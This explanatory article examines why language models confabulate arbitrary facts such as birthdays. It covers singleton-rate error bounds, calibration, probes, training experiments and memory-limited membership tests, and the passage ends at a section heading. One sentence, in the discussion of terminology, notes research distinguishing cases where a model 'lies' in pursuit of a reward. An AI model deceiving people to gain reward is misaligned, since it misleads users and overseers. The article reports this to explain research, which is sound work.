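# Which kinds of knowledge a language model cannot tell apart from its own confabulation

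## What separates a fact that follows from a pattern from one that must be memorized?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce an answer that is specific, plausible and false, worded exactly like a correct one. Most researchers call such an answer a hallucination; some prefer confabulation. Models produce them far more often for some kinds of fact than for others. A model that has processed enough English can form the plural of a noun that appeared nowhere in its training text, because a rule covers the case. But no rule gives a stranger's birthday, and a model that never stored the date can still output a day and a month that a reader cannot tell from a stored date. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything inside the model differs between the two cases, and they require separate terms for several things that are easily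 confused.

### One set of weights for grammar and for facts

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Everything the network computes depends on its weights, which are numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm runs the network over trillions of tokens of text and keeps adjusting the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in the text. A later stage, post-training, turns the resulting base model into an assistant that answers questions.

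Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates what a network can learn by predicting the next word, using unfinished sentences such as "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". Completing the first takes arithmetic and completing the second takes a fact about Virginia Woolf, but training treats them the same way, making a small correction to the same weights based on the right token.

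A language model has no separate list of facts that a program could check for a missing entry. A database query for a missing birthday returns no rows, but a network given the words "was born on" returns probabilities that add up to one, whatever its training text contained. The last step of the calculation usually gives every candidate token a probability above zero, as Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. The training text also has no labels marking statements as true or false. The network gets only examples of fluent language, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains for general readers.

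Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate the consequence with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. On a phone keyboard, "sandwich" is an excellent suggestion after "tuna", but a program that generates text from the same probabilities produces false reports of what people ate. The program is also unlikely to continue with "never mind, I have no idea" if its training documents rarely contain such retractions.

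### Facts with a pattern and facts without one

A derivable fact follows from patterns or rules, even if no training text stated it. An arbitrary fact can't be predicted from any pattern, so a model has to store it. Kalai and Vempala distinguish the two as "systematic" and "arbitrary" facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) calls the arbitrary kind random facts and gives phone numbers and biographical details as examples.

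Facts fall on a scale from derivable to arbitrary. The plural of "printer" is at the derivable end, although some English plurals, such as "oxen", are arbitrary. A birthplace is somewhere in the middle. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) uses the example of the writer Astrid Lindgren, whose Swedish-sounding name makes Sweden a good guess. But such a name does little to identify the town, and it misleads when the person was born abroad to Swedish emigrants. A birthday is at the arbitrary end, since a person's name, job and nationality leave all 365 dates about equally likely.

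In information theory, if the patterns a model has learned give the correct answer a probability *p*, memorizing that answer takes about log₂(1/*p*) further bits. A regular plural needs almost none, because *p* is close to 1, while a birthday takes about 8.5 bits for everybody. For birthplace, the number varies from person to person. Suppose that, given a surname, the probability of being born in Sweden is 0.9. The birthplace of someone born there takes 0.15 bits to memorize, while that of a namesake born in a country with a probability of 0.01 takes 6.6. The same question can be nearly derivable for one person and largely arbitrary for another with the same surname.

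Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the arbitrary end an exact definition. Each question *c* has a set of possible answers *R*, and a uniform random draw fixes the correct one, *a*, independently of the answer to every other question. It follows that

P(*a* = *r* | the answers to all other questions) = 1/|*R*| for every *r* in *R*.

Someone who knows a million other people's birthdays still has only a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the next person's. Real birthdays closely fit the definition of a fact that must be memorized, though not exactly, since twins share a date and births cluster by season.

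A fact can be derivable even if a given model fails to derive it. The number of Ds in DEEPSEEK follows from the spelling, but a model may receive the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, with no list of letters to count. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model, and errors about birthdays to missing information. Many derivations also start from arbitrary facts. In an example from Xu and colleagues, Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, so Carol is Alice's grandmother. The rule is reusable, but the model must memorize both premises to derive the conclusion.

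### What a well-behaved model should do

How often a fact appeared in training also matters. A singleton is an arbitrary fact that appears exactly once in the training data, such as a date of birth in a single obituary. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, and Kalai and colleagues use it to set a lower bound on the error rate of certain models. Crossing the kind of fact with its frequency gives six cases. In some, the right response is abstention, such as saying "I don't know".

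| | Seen often | Seen once | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Derivable** | Answer, from memory or from the rule (the plural of "cat") | Answer from the rule (the plural of a rare technical noun) | Answer from the rule (the plural of a word coined this morning) |
| **Arbitrary** | Answer from memory (Einstein's birthday) | Answer if the weights retained the fact, otherwise abstain (the obituary date) | Abstain (the birthday of someone whom no training text mentions) |

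Frequency makes little difference to the correct behaviour for derivable facts but decides it for arbitrary ones. The difficulty is clearest in the right-hand column, where both cells concern statements the model has never processed but the correct behaviours are opposite. Kalai and Vempala compare a made-up book title with the inequality 17 < 124398. Perhaps nobody has ever written down either. A model should be free to produce the inequality but should not produce the title, and they think it conceivable that language models can represent the difference.

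Researchers disagree about how to treat the obituary date. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, draws questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most models trained on it, and counts a refusal as a fault. That makes sense for measuring how well a model absorbed its training text. But if a model has lost the date, "I don't know" is still the better answer for someone who wants it, even if the date was in the training data. For the bottom right cell, *HalluLens* asks about things that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, and accepts only a refusal. Guo and Li simplify further with a closed-world assumption, which treats every claim absent from the training data as false. An ideal model then only has to distinguish the facts it was trained on from everything else.

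A guessable birthplace falls between the two rows. A sensible reply gives only what the pattern supports ("probably Sweden, but I don't know the town"). How confident a model should be before answering depends on the penalty for a mistake, and Kalai and colleagues propose stating that penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, and a blind guess at a birthday loses almost nine on average.

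### Four questions about one answer

When a model outputs a date of birth, we can ask separately whether the date is correct, whether the training text contained it, whether anyone could have derived it from other facts, and whether the model registers which of these holds. Here "registers" means only that some number inside the network, or the probabilities it outputs, differs systematically between the cases, and doesn't imply awareness.

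Whether a claim is true and whether it appears in the training text are separate questions, though their answers often agree. Carol can be Alice's grandmother even if no training text says so. In Xu and colleagues' mathematical model, one random draw determines which basic claims are true, and a separate draw determines which of those true claims enter the training set. Training text also repeats popular misconceptions, so a false answer can agree with it. Bang and colleagues do not count such an answer as a hallucination.

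A model can also give a true answer by luck. A blind guess at a birthday is right once in 365 tries, and a guess based on a surname is right far more often, so a correct answer alone is weak evidence that the model recalled anything. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a 2016 article on the philosophy of human memory, describes "veridical confabulation", in which the process that usually invents a false memory happens to produce an accurate one.

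A model may also fail to produce a fact that was in its training text. A fact is encoded if the weights hold it, and recallable if the model can produce it when asked. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tests for access by rewording the question and changing the settings for picking tokens. If the model answers correctly under any equivalent version, it had access to the fact. If it never does, the fact may be missing or merely out of reach, and the test cannot tell which.

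Some false answers have a real basis in the training text. For example, a model can give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it has learned a strong link between him and the city. Researchers call this an associated error, in which the model gives an answer that is strongly linked to the subject but does not fit the relation in question. An internal signal that the model is familiar with Obama would be accurate but would not flag the mistake.

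### The instruments

The network computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. For instance, when a model processes "Obama was born in", one middle layer computes a hidden state at "Obama".

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden states, such as whether a person's name is real or invented. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course page on interpreting neural networks, describes how to train one. A researcher runs the model on labelled examples, saves the hidden states *h*, and fits the formula *ŷ* = *Wh* + *b* to predict the labels, without changing the model's own weights. The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used for fitting. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information in an easily readable form, but it does not prove that the model uses it. A probe could therefore find a clear signal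 for "unknown" that has no effect on the model's answers.

Researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. If a detector of confabulations has an AUROC of 0.8, and we randomly pair invented birthdays with recalled ones, it gives the invented birthday the higher score in 80% of pairs. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't determine where to set the cut-off.

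Calibration is agreement between stated or implied probabilities and how often the answers are right. In the standard example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala stress that this is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average every morning also meets it. Similarly, a model that assigns 1/365 to every date is well calibrated on birthdays without having memorized any, and a program that samples from those probabilities will still print a specific date.

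### Confabulation, lie, hallucination

A liar says something they believe is false in order to deceive, but people who confabulate do not. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, a 2026 article, describes human confabulations as false memories that fill gaps, are often coherent, and are typically believed by the people who have them. Doctors see them in dementia and Korsakoff's syndrome. When a model makes up a birthday it has not learned, "confabulation" fits better than "lying" because the model has no true date to withhold. The similarity is only functional, since human confabulation involves a breakdown of monitoring in a conscious mind. Some false model outputs may still count as lies. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, distinguishes cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward.

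Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, objects that the term "hallucination" places the error in perception. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) also traces how the term's meaning has changed. In machine translation it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarization it covered any statement the document did not support, even a true one. It now commonly means a fluent factual error. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes, being fictional, has no real address. This answer is a hallucination by the standard of summarization but not by that of general question answering. Surveys also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's input, from extrinsic ones, such as a wrong birthday, which the input can neither support nor refute.

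"Confabulation" also has two technical meanings. The *Nature* article reserves it for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, as when a model names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. Kim and colleagues reserve it for confident errors that no rewording or change of settings corrects, so they would call the sotorasib case a "semantic illusion". The ordinary sense of the word, a specific, plausible and false answer given as if it were known, covers both.

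## Why does training on true text still lead to invented facts?

Some false answers repeat falsehoods from the training text. But a model would still invent birthdays if every sentence it trained on were true, and we can estimate how often by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The argument uses a statistical method from the Second World War.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

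The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next item in a sample will be one not seen before. It divides the number of items seen exactly once by the size of the sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park while breaking Enigma ciphers, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose someone collects ten mentions of birthdays from newspapers. Four give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different private person's. Three people appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that an eleventh mention will concern somebody new is 3/10, or 30%.

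To see why this works, suppose we pick one of the ten mentions at random. The other nine will include the same person unless the mention is of one of the three private people, so it is new compared with the other nine in three cases out of ten. An eleventh mention should be new compared with the first ten about as often. We don't need to assume anything about how many people there are or how often newspapers mention each of them.

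The missing mass is the chance that the next draw is something absent from the sample. Ten mentions give only a rough estimate of it, but the estimate improves quickly as the sample grows. Under a guarantee that Kalai and Vempala use, an estimate from a million mentions is within about 0.7 percentage points of the missing mass, with 99% probability.

### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to language models in 2023, under conditions chosen to favour the model. The training set consists of *n* documents, drawn independently from one unchanging source. Each document states at most one fact, and every statement is true. Nobody prompts the model, which simply generates documents of its own. The facts are arbitrary in a strong sense: given the training set, all statements absent from it are equally likely to be true. False statements also vastly outnumber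 true ones. With a probability of at least 99%,

confabulation rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements / number of false ones) − 7/√*n*.

The last two terms are tiny for large training sets and for facts with many possible false versions, so the first two matter most.

Suppose the missing mass is 30%, meaning that 30% of the source's future documents will state facts absent from the training set. To match the source, a calibrated model must give about 30% of its probability to new statements. Almost all possible new statements are false, and the training set doesn't show which ones are true, so nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements.

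Calibration here applies to whole statements. The statements to which the model gives a probability *z* must also have an average probability of *z* in the source. A word-by-word definition would prove little, because trigram models, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two, meet it and still mostly generate gibberish.

This lower bound can't be made much higher without further assumptions. Kalai and Vempala describe a crude program that memorizes the training facts and spreads a share of its probability, equal to the singleton rate, evenly over all other statements. The program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its confabulation rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

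The bound also holds separately for each type of fact. If half of all posts about what somebody had for lunch appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunch reports it generates. Titles of books and articles should have a low singleton rate, because authors and indexes repeat them in many places. But a low rate does not guarantee accuracy, and invented references are among the best-known errors of language models. The next section discusses Kalai and Vempala's suspicion that the cause is limited memory.

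### Generating is harder than checking

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues derived a more general version of the result that also covers prompts and abstentions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the final version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature*. They compare generating a valid statement with the seemingly easier task of answering "Is this statement valid?"

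Their test for the second task takes half of its examples from the training source, all of them valid. The other half are errors picked at random from the set *E* of plausible errors. Any language model already contains a classifier for this test: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and label it an error otherwise. If *V* is the set of valid statements, then

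err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test examples that its classifier labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The miscalibration term *δ* is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source give to all statements above the threshold.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each false statement that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

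Now suppose the classifier rejects true statements that make up 10% of the test. Only half of the test comes from the source, so these statements make up 20% of the source's text. A calibrated model must also give about 20% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The true ones can take up little of that, because they are few and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so most of it goes to false statements.

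A single birthday shows how tight the inequality can be. A model with no information about the date gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. Its classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and mislabels half of the test. By the inequality, the model's error rate must be at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.73%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

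The same inequality applies to facts that can be derived from a rule, where the classifier fails because the model fits the rule poorly. For example, "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from only the previous two, "out of", so if the two sentences are equally common, it errs at least half the time. Newer designs don't have that limit. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Improvements like these would not supply a birthday that the training text omits.

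### The bound for arbitrary facts

For arbitrary facts, the classifier's error rate follows from a count of singletons. Kalai and colleagues take the answers to be uniform and independent, as in their definition of arbitrary facts. Some questions come up more often than others, with the same frequencies in training and in use. For each question, the source text either gives the correct answer or abstains, and both count as valid. Their Arbitrary Facts theorem then holds for any training algorithm and *N* training examples, with a probability of at least 99%:

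err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E_c*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

The singleton rate, sr, estimates the missing mass and does not count abstentions. In the second term, |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and the formula uses the question with the fewest. The numerator, 2, is the number of valid responses, which are the right answer and "I don't know". With 364 wrong dates, this term lowers the bound by about half a percentage point. For true-or-false questions it equals 2, which makes the bound useless, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice. The third term allows for chance in the sampling of the training set, and *δ* is again the miscalibration.

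The table works through birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.2.

| | 1 million examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Subtract for valid responses, 2/364 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Subtract for sampling, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | 11.8 | 1.5 |
| **Minimum error rate, before subtracting *δ*** | **7.7%** | **18.0%** |

More training examples make the theorem's guarantee tighter without necessarily making the model worse. With 100,000 examples, the sampling term alone is about 33 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although a calibrated model would probably still err at a similar rate.

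The second half of the theorem shows that the bound is close to the best possible. Some calibrated algorithm has an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|*E_c*| + 1) + 13/√*N*, again with 99% probability. For 100 million examples, this upper limit is 20.1%, so the lowest error rate a perfectly calibrated model can reliably achieve is between 18.0% and 20.1%.

Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This summary is slightly imprecise because it omits small corrections and reads as if the singleton rate were a share of distinct facts, when it is a share of training examples. In the newspaper sample, three of the five people appear only once, but they account for only three of the ten examples, so the singleton rate is 30%. The error rate is also weighted by how often each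 question comes up, so a user who asks only about obscure people should expect more errors than the theorem's average.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contains the proof. If the training set omits somebody's birthday, training produces the same weights whatever the birthday is, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. A classifier fixed before that draw can do no better than chance at separating the true date from false ones, so on average it mislabels half of the test items about such people. These errors amount to about half the missing mass, and doubling them gives an error rate close to the full missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

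The errors in the proof are about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training set. A model could memorize every singleton and still reach the minimum error rate. Like the three private people in the newspaper sample, singletons only indicate how much the training set has missed.

### Why pretraining forces the errors

The bound guarantees errors only if miscalibration is small. A program that reprints true training documents at random never errs. But if the missing mass is 20%, the program gives zero probability to statements that will make up 20% of the source's future text. Its miscalibration is therefore 20%, and subtracting that from the singleton rate leaves a bound of about zero.

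Pretraining penalizes that program severely. It minimizes cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over texts *x* from the source, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives *x*. If the model gives even one new text a probability of zero, this loss is infinite.

Milder miscalibration also raises the loss. Suppose statements above the threshold make up 70% of the source text but get only 60% of the model's probability. Multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above one, then rescaling so that all probabilities again add up to one, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues calculate that the slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier is exactly *δ* in size. If this one crude adjustment no longer helps after training, *δ* is zero, though the model can still be far from perfect in every other respect.

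Experiments support the link between pretraining and calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights on four sets of questions. They sampled many answers to each question and used another language model to group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. When the largest group held about 70% of the samples, its answer was right about 70% of the time. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, nor were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

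Post-training can therefore avoid the minimum error rate that the bound implies, because *δ* need not stay near zero once developers reward a model for something other than matching its training text. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and abstains on everything else. They reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, arguing that it holds only for base models. In their *Nature* article they write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated".

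Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text does not have the same effect. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the people who wrote its training text did, and they abstained when they themselves lacked the answer. Obituary writers, for example, usually know the date of birth, so they rarely leave it out.

A model that gives up calibration can still invent facts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, attribute the unavoidable false statements in Kalai and Vempala's setting to the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training set, which they call innovation. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, no way of choosing among them improves the odds. If one unseen birthday claim in 365 is true, then on average 364 of every 365 new claims will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. They also prove that a larger training set alone can't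 eliminate errors if the model still produces new statements. To avoid errors about arbitrary facts, the model has to repeat what it has stored or abstain.

### Experiments with singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these relationships by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was an IMDb film record listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns copied each record a random number of times, trained each model on 10,000 draws from the copies, and had it generate 10,000 records. A bigram model can produce plausible falsehoods by joining the start of one film's record to the end of another's.

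As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The increase fits the theory, and the slope of one half is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too. But the singleton rate alone predicts that share poorly. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, and they treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

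They then raised miscalibration while holding the singleton rate fixed, by counting a small subset of the training records twice. In bigram models trained on 5,000 records, doing this for 312 records (about 6%) halved the share of false records in some cases. Counting every record twice had no effect, because the model's probabilities depend only on relative counts.

For a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns took four small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on invented biographies. Two of the models were from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family. Each biography had seven attributes, including birth date, home town and employer, and the singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again made fewer false statements when the singleton rate was lower. At a singleton rate of 27.65%, the smallest T5 model's rate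 of false statements fell by about 40% when Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last part of training.

The result depended on the type of model. Repetition late in training increased false statements in both GPT-2 models, which have the decoder-only design that most current chatbots use. Repetition early in training reduced false statements in those models, but only by 8–10%, and did not reduce them in the T5 models. All four models are tiny by current standards, and fine-tuning on 10,000 biographies is very different from pretraining on trillions of tokens.

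The 40% figure also measures free generation, in which the prompt doesn't name a person. Miao and Kearns separately prompted the models with a name and checked the completed fact. Accuracy on that test stayed near its level before the intervention, while models that trained normally kept improving slowly. Miao and Kearns explain that repetition moves probability towards facts the model has learned with high confidence. The model then writes more about people it has learned well, which does little to help a user who asks about someone else.

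### How far the assumptions matter

The assumption that all answers to a question are equally likely often fails for birthplaces. Take people who don't appear in the training text but whose surnames imply a 90% chance that they were born in Sweden. A calibrated model answers "Sweden" 90% of the time, so it errs on at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of such questions, compared with 99.7% for birthdays. Always answering "Sweden" would cut the errors to 10%, but the model would no longer be calibrated. The missing mass could be the same for birthplaces and birthdays, so the singleton rate overstates how often a model must err on partly predictable facts.

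Kalai and Vempala allow for some predictability with a factor *r*, which measures how much likelier the likeliest unseen statement is than the average one. It multiplies one of the terms they subtract in their bound. If many people eat the same lunch every day, *r* becomes so large that the bound guarantees nothing. This is reasonable because a model could then learn those habits and err less.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop the assumption of equal likelihood. They point out that it makes a model very unlikely to produce a new true statement, whereas scientific data make some untested statements much more plausible than others. They instead assume a limited set of candidate statements, each with a probability between *α* and *β* of being true. The expected ratio of true to false statements among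 the candidates a model generates then lies between *α*/(1 − *α*) and *β*/(1 − *β*). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model produces on average one falsehood for each discovery.

They tested this by training models from two families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects on gene activity. The correct outputs came from data published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more correct new proposals. So a higher singleton rate goes with more new statements, both true and false, and how many are true depends on how strong the underlying patterns are. Birthdays follow no useful pattern, so nearly all new statements about them are false.

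Other simplifications probably make the bound too low for real models. Real training text contains errors, people can phrase one fact in many ways, and users ask questions that differ from the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect each to add errors. Kalai and Vempala concede that some features of real text, such as documents that contain several related facts, could have the opposite effect.

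### A model can track its gaps and still fill them

The theorem limits how well a model can answer, but not how well it can distinguish questions answered in its training data from other questions. The algorithm in the second half of the proof illustrates this. According to the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the algorithm records exactly which questions the training set answered. It gives the stored answer to those questions and, for any other question, assigns equal probability to every possible answer. If the source never abstains, a stored birthday gets a probability of 1, while each possible date for a person whose birthday isn't stored gets 1/365.

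Those probabilities separate the recalled dates from the invented ones perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. Yet the program still prints invented dates at almost exactly the rate the theorem requires, because to be calibrated it must give a date wherever the source would. It has no way to rank an unknown person's true birthday above the other 364 dates, so its AUROC on that task is 0.5, and no amount of record-keeping would raise it.

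A trained network has no such explicit record, but pretraining may produce something similar. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that to become calibrated, a network must be able to predict, before it generates the first token, how its answers will be distributed. Otherwise it could not make an answer it gives too often less likely, because that adjustment has to start at the first token. The prediction requires information about what the network will output, but not about which answer is correct. They proved parts of this account and conjecture the rest, and their experiments agree with its predictions. If this account is right, a base model about to invent a birthday already contains information that its answer could be almost any date.

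## Could a model that had seen every fact still accept false ones?

A model could perfectly separate recalled dates from invented ones if it kept an exact record of which questions its training set answered. But that record takes up memory, and the model can store it only in its weights. Guo and Li work out how much memory a model needs for this and what happens when it has less. To rule out missing facts, which cause the errors in the singleton theorem, they make a closed-world assumption that the model trains on every true fact and all other claims are false. They prove that a model with limited memory will still accept some false claims as confidently as true ones if it minimizes the usual training loss.

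### Checking a list in too little space

Checking whether a claim is on a list of known facts is a membership test. Programmers who need a compact test often use a Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions, which are fixed formulas, each turn an item's text into a random-looking position in the row. To add an item, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To check an item, the program returns "yes" if all the bits at that item's positions are 1.

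An item on the list always gets a "yes", because nothing resets its bits. An item that isn't on the list gets a "yes" by accident if other items happen to have set all of its bits, and nothing in the filter marks that answer as an accident. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018) explains that if a share *ρ* of the row is 1 and the filter uses *k* hash functions, the probability of an accidental "yes" is very close to *ρ*ᵏ. With half the bits set and seven hash functions, it is about 1 in 128.

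*Data Portraits* (2023) describes a working Bloom filter that checks whether a short string occurs in the Pile, a large collection of training text for language models. On new text from the *New York Times*, the filter wrongly accepted 0.07% of the strings that were not in the Pile, slightly below the 0.1% its builders had aimed for. More bits would have lowered the rate. People accept some errors because an exact list is much bigger. An exact list of 15,145 random 15-letter strings takes at least 58 bits per string, while a Bloom filter with an error rate of 0.1% takes about 14, however long the strings are.

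### How many false claims get in

A counting argument gives the minimum memory that any such test needs, whether it is a Bloom filter or a neural network. Suppose that *n* claims, picked at random from a huge number of possible claims, are true, and that the model has *b* bits of memory for each. Its memory can then be in 2ᵇⁿ different states, and in each state the model accepts some share *q* of all possible claims. A state works for a set of facts only if the model accepts all *n* of them, which for a random set has a probability of about *q*ⁿ. For every possible set to have a working state, 2ᵇⁿ × *q*ⁿ must be at least 1, so *q* must be at least 2⁻ᵇ. Since true claims are a negligible share of all claims, the model must also accept at least about 2⁻ᵇ of the false ones.

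Each extra bit per fact halves the share of false claims the model accepts. For birthdays, a possible claim pairs any conceivable name with one of 365 dates, and almost none of those names appear in the training set.

| Memory per fact | Minimum share of false claims accepted | Average number of dates accepted for an unseen name |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 25% | 91 |
| 5 bits | 3.1% | 11 |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.36 |
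| 15 bits | 0.003% | 0.01 |

The bound limits how many false claims the model accepts but does not determine which ones. With 10 bits per person, for example, a model could store each date exactly, which takes 8.5 bits, and use the other 1.5 to recognize names. It would then accept no wrong dates for people in its training set, but it would mistake 36% of unseen names for known ones and accept one date for each. It could instead spread its errors evenly, accepting an average of 0.36 wrong dates per person, whether or not the person was in its training set.

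A model that accepts only a tiny share of false claims can still accept a large number of them. There are ten trillion possible 13-digit ID numbers, so a model that memorized a list of them using 10 bits per number would also accept about 10 billion numbers that aren't on the list.

### Why lower confidence does not mark the errors

In the counting argument, the model can only accept or reject each claim. If it could instead assign any probability, it might give doubtful claims intermediate ones, and a cut-off could then remove them. Log loss, the standard training penalty, seems to encourage this. The penalty is −ln *x* when the model gives a true claim probability *x*, and −ln(1 − *x*) when it gives a false claim that probability, so it penalizes confident errors heavily.

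Guo and Li prove that a model with limited memory does best when it gives the same high score to every fact and to a share 2⁻ᵇ of false claims, and zero to all other false claims. No other distribution of scores does as well.

The proof relies on a formula for the least memory per fact that a given pattern of scores requires:

memory per fact = average over facts of log₂(share of facts with that score / share of false claims with that score).

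This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If all facts get the same score and a share *q* of false claims also gets it, the formula gives log₂(1/*q*) bits. Giving false claims middling scores that no fact receives would save no memory. Such a score would also identify a claim as false, so the model could avoid the penalty by giving the claim zero instead.

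Suppose the model has 2 bits per fact, and that training gives equal total weight to true and false claims. The best score for the facts is then 80%. A quarter of false claims also score 80%, and the other three quarters score zero. These scores are well calibrated on a quiz with equal numbers of true and false claims, because 80% of the claims that score 80% are true. The AUROC for telling facts from false claims is 0.875, but only because some false claims score zero. The score can't separate the facts from the false claims that also score 80%, so any cut-off that removes those false claims also removes every fact.

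### Forgetting as an alternative

A model can reduce these errors by giving up some facts. Xu and colleagues derive the trade-off for a model that accepts a share *α* of the facts. If *β* is the share of false claims it accepts, then

log₂(1/*β*) ≤ (*b* + *h*(*α*))/*α*,

where *h*(*α*) = −*α* log₂ *α* − (1 − *α*) log₂(1 − *α*), which is never more than one bit. With 2 bits per fact, a model that accepts every fact must accept 25% of false claims. If it accepts 90% of the facts, the minimum falls to about 15%, and if it accepts half of them, to 1.6%. A model that keeps only a fifth of the facts could get down to 0.008%.

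Guo and Li also describe a filter that comes as close as desired to this limit for long lists, but it is too slow for practical use. They conclude that no choice of cut-off, and no chain of verification steps that ends in a score, can beat the trade-off. A model with finite memory also cannot get the rate down to exactly zero in an unlimited universe of claims unless it rejects everything.

The figures also make forgetting look more attractive than the title of Guo and Li's paper suggests, since giving up half the facts cuts the false claims accepted by a factor of about 16. The model accepts a quarter of false claims because log loss imposes an extremely large penalty for giving any true claim a score near zero. Limited space alone would not force it to. A developer who minded false answers more than missing ones could choose a different point on the same curve, and the model would then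 say "I don't know" to many questions that its training text answered.

### Random strings, ID numbers and books

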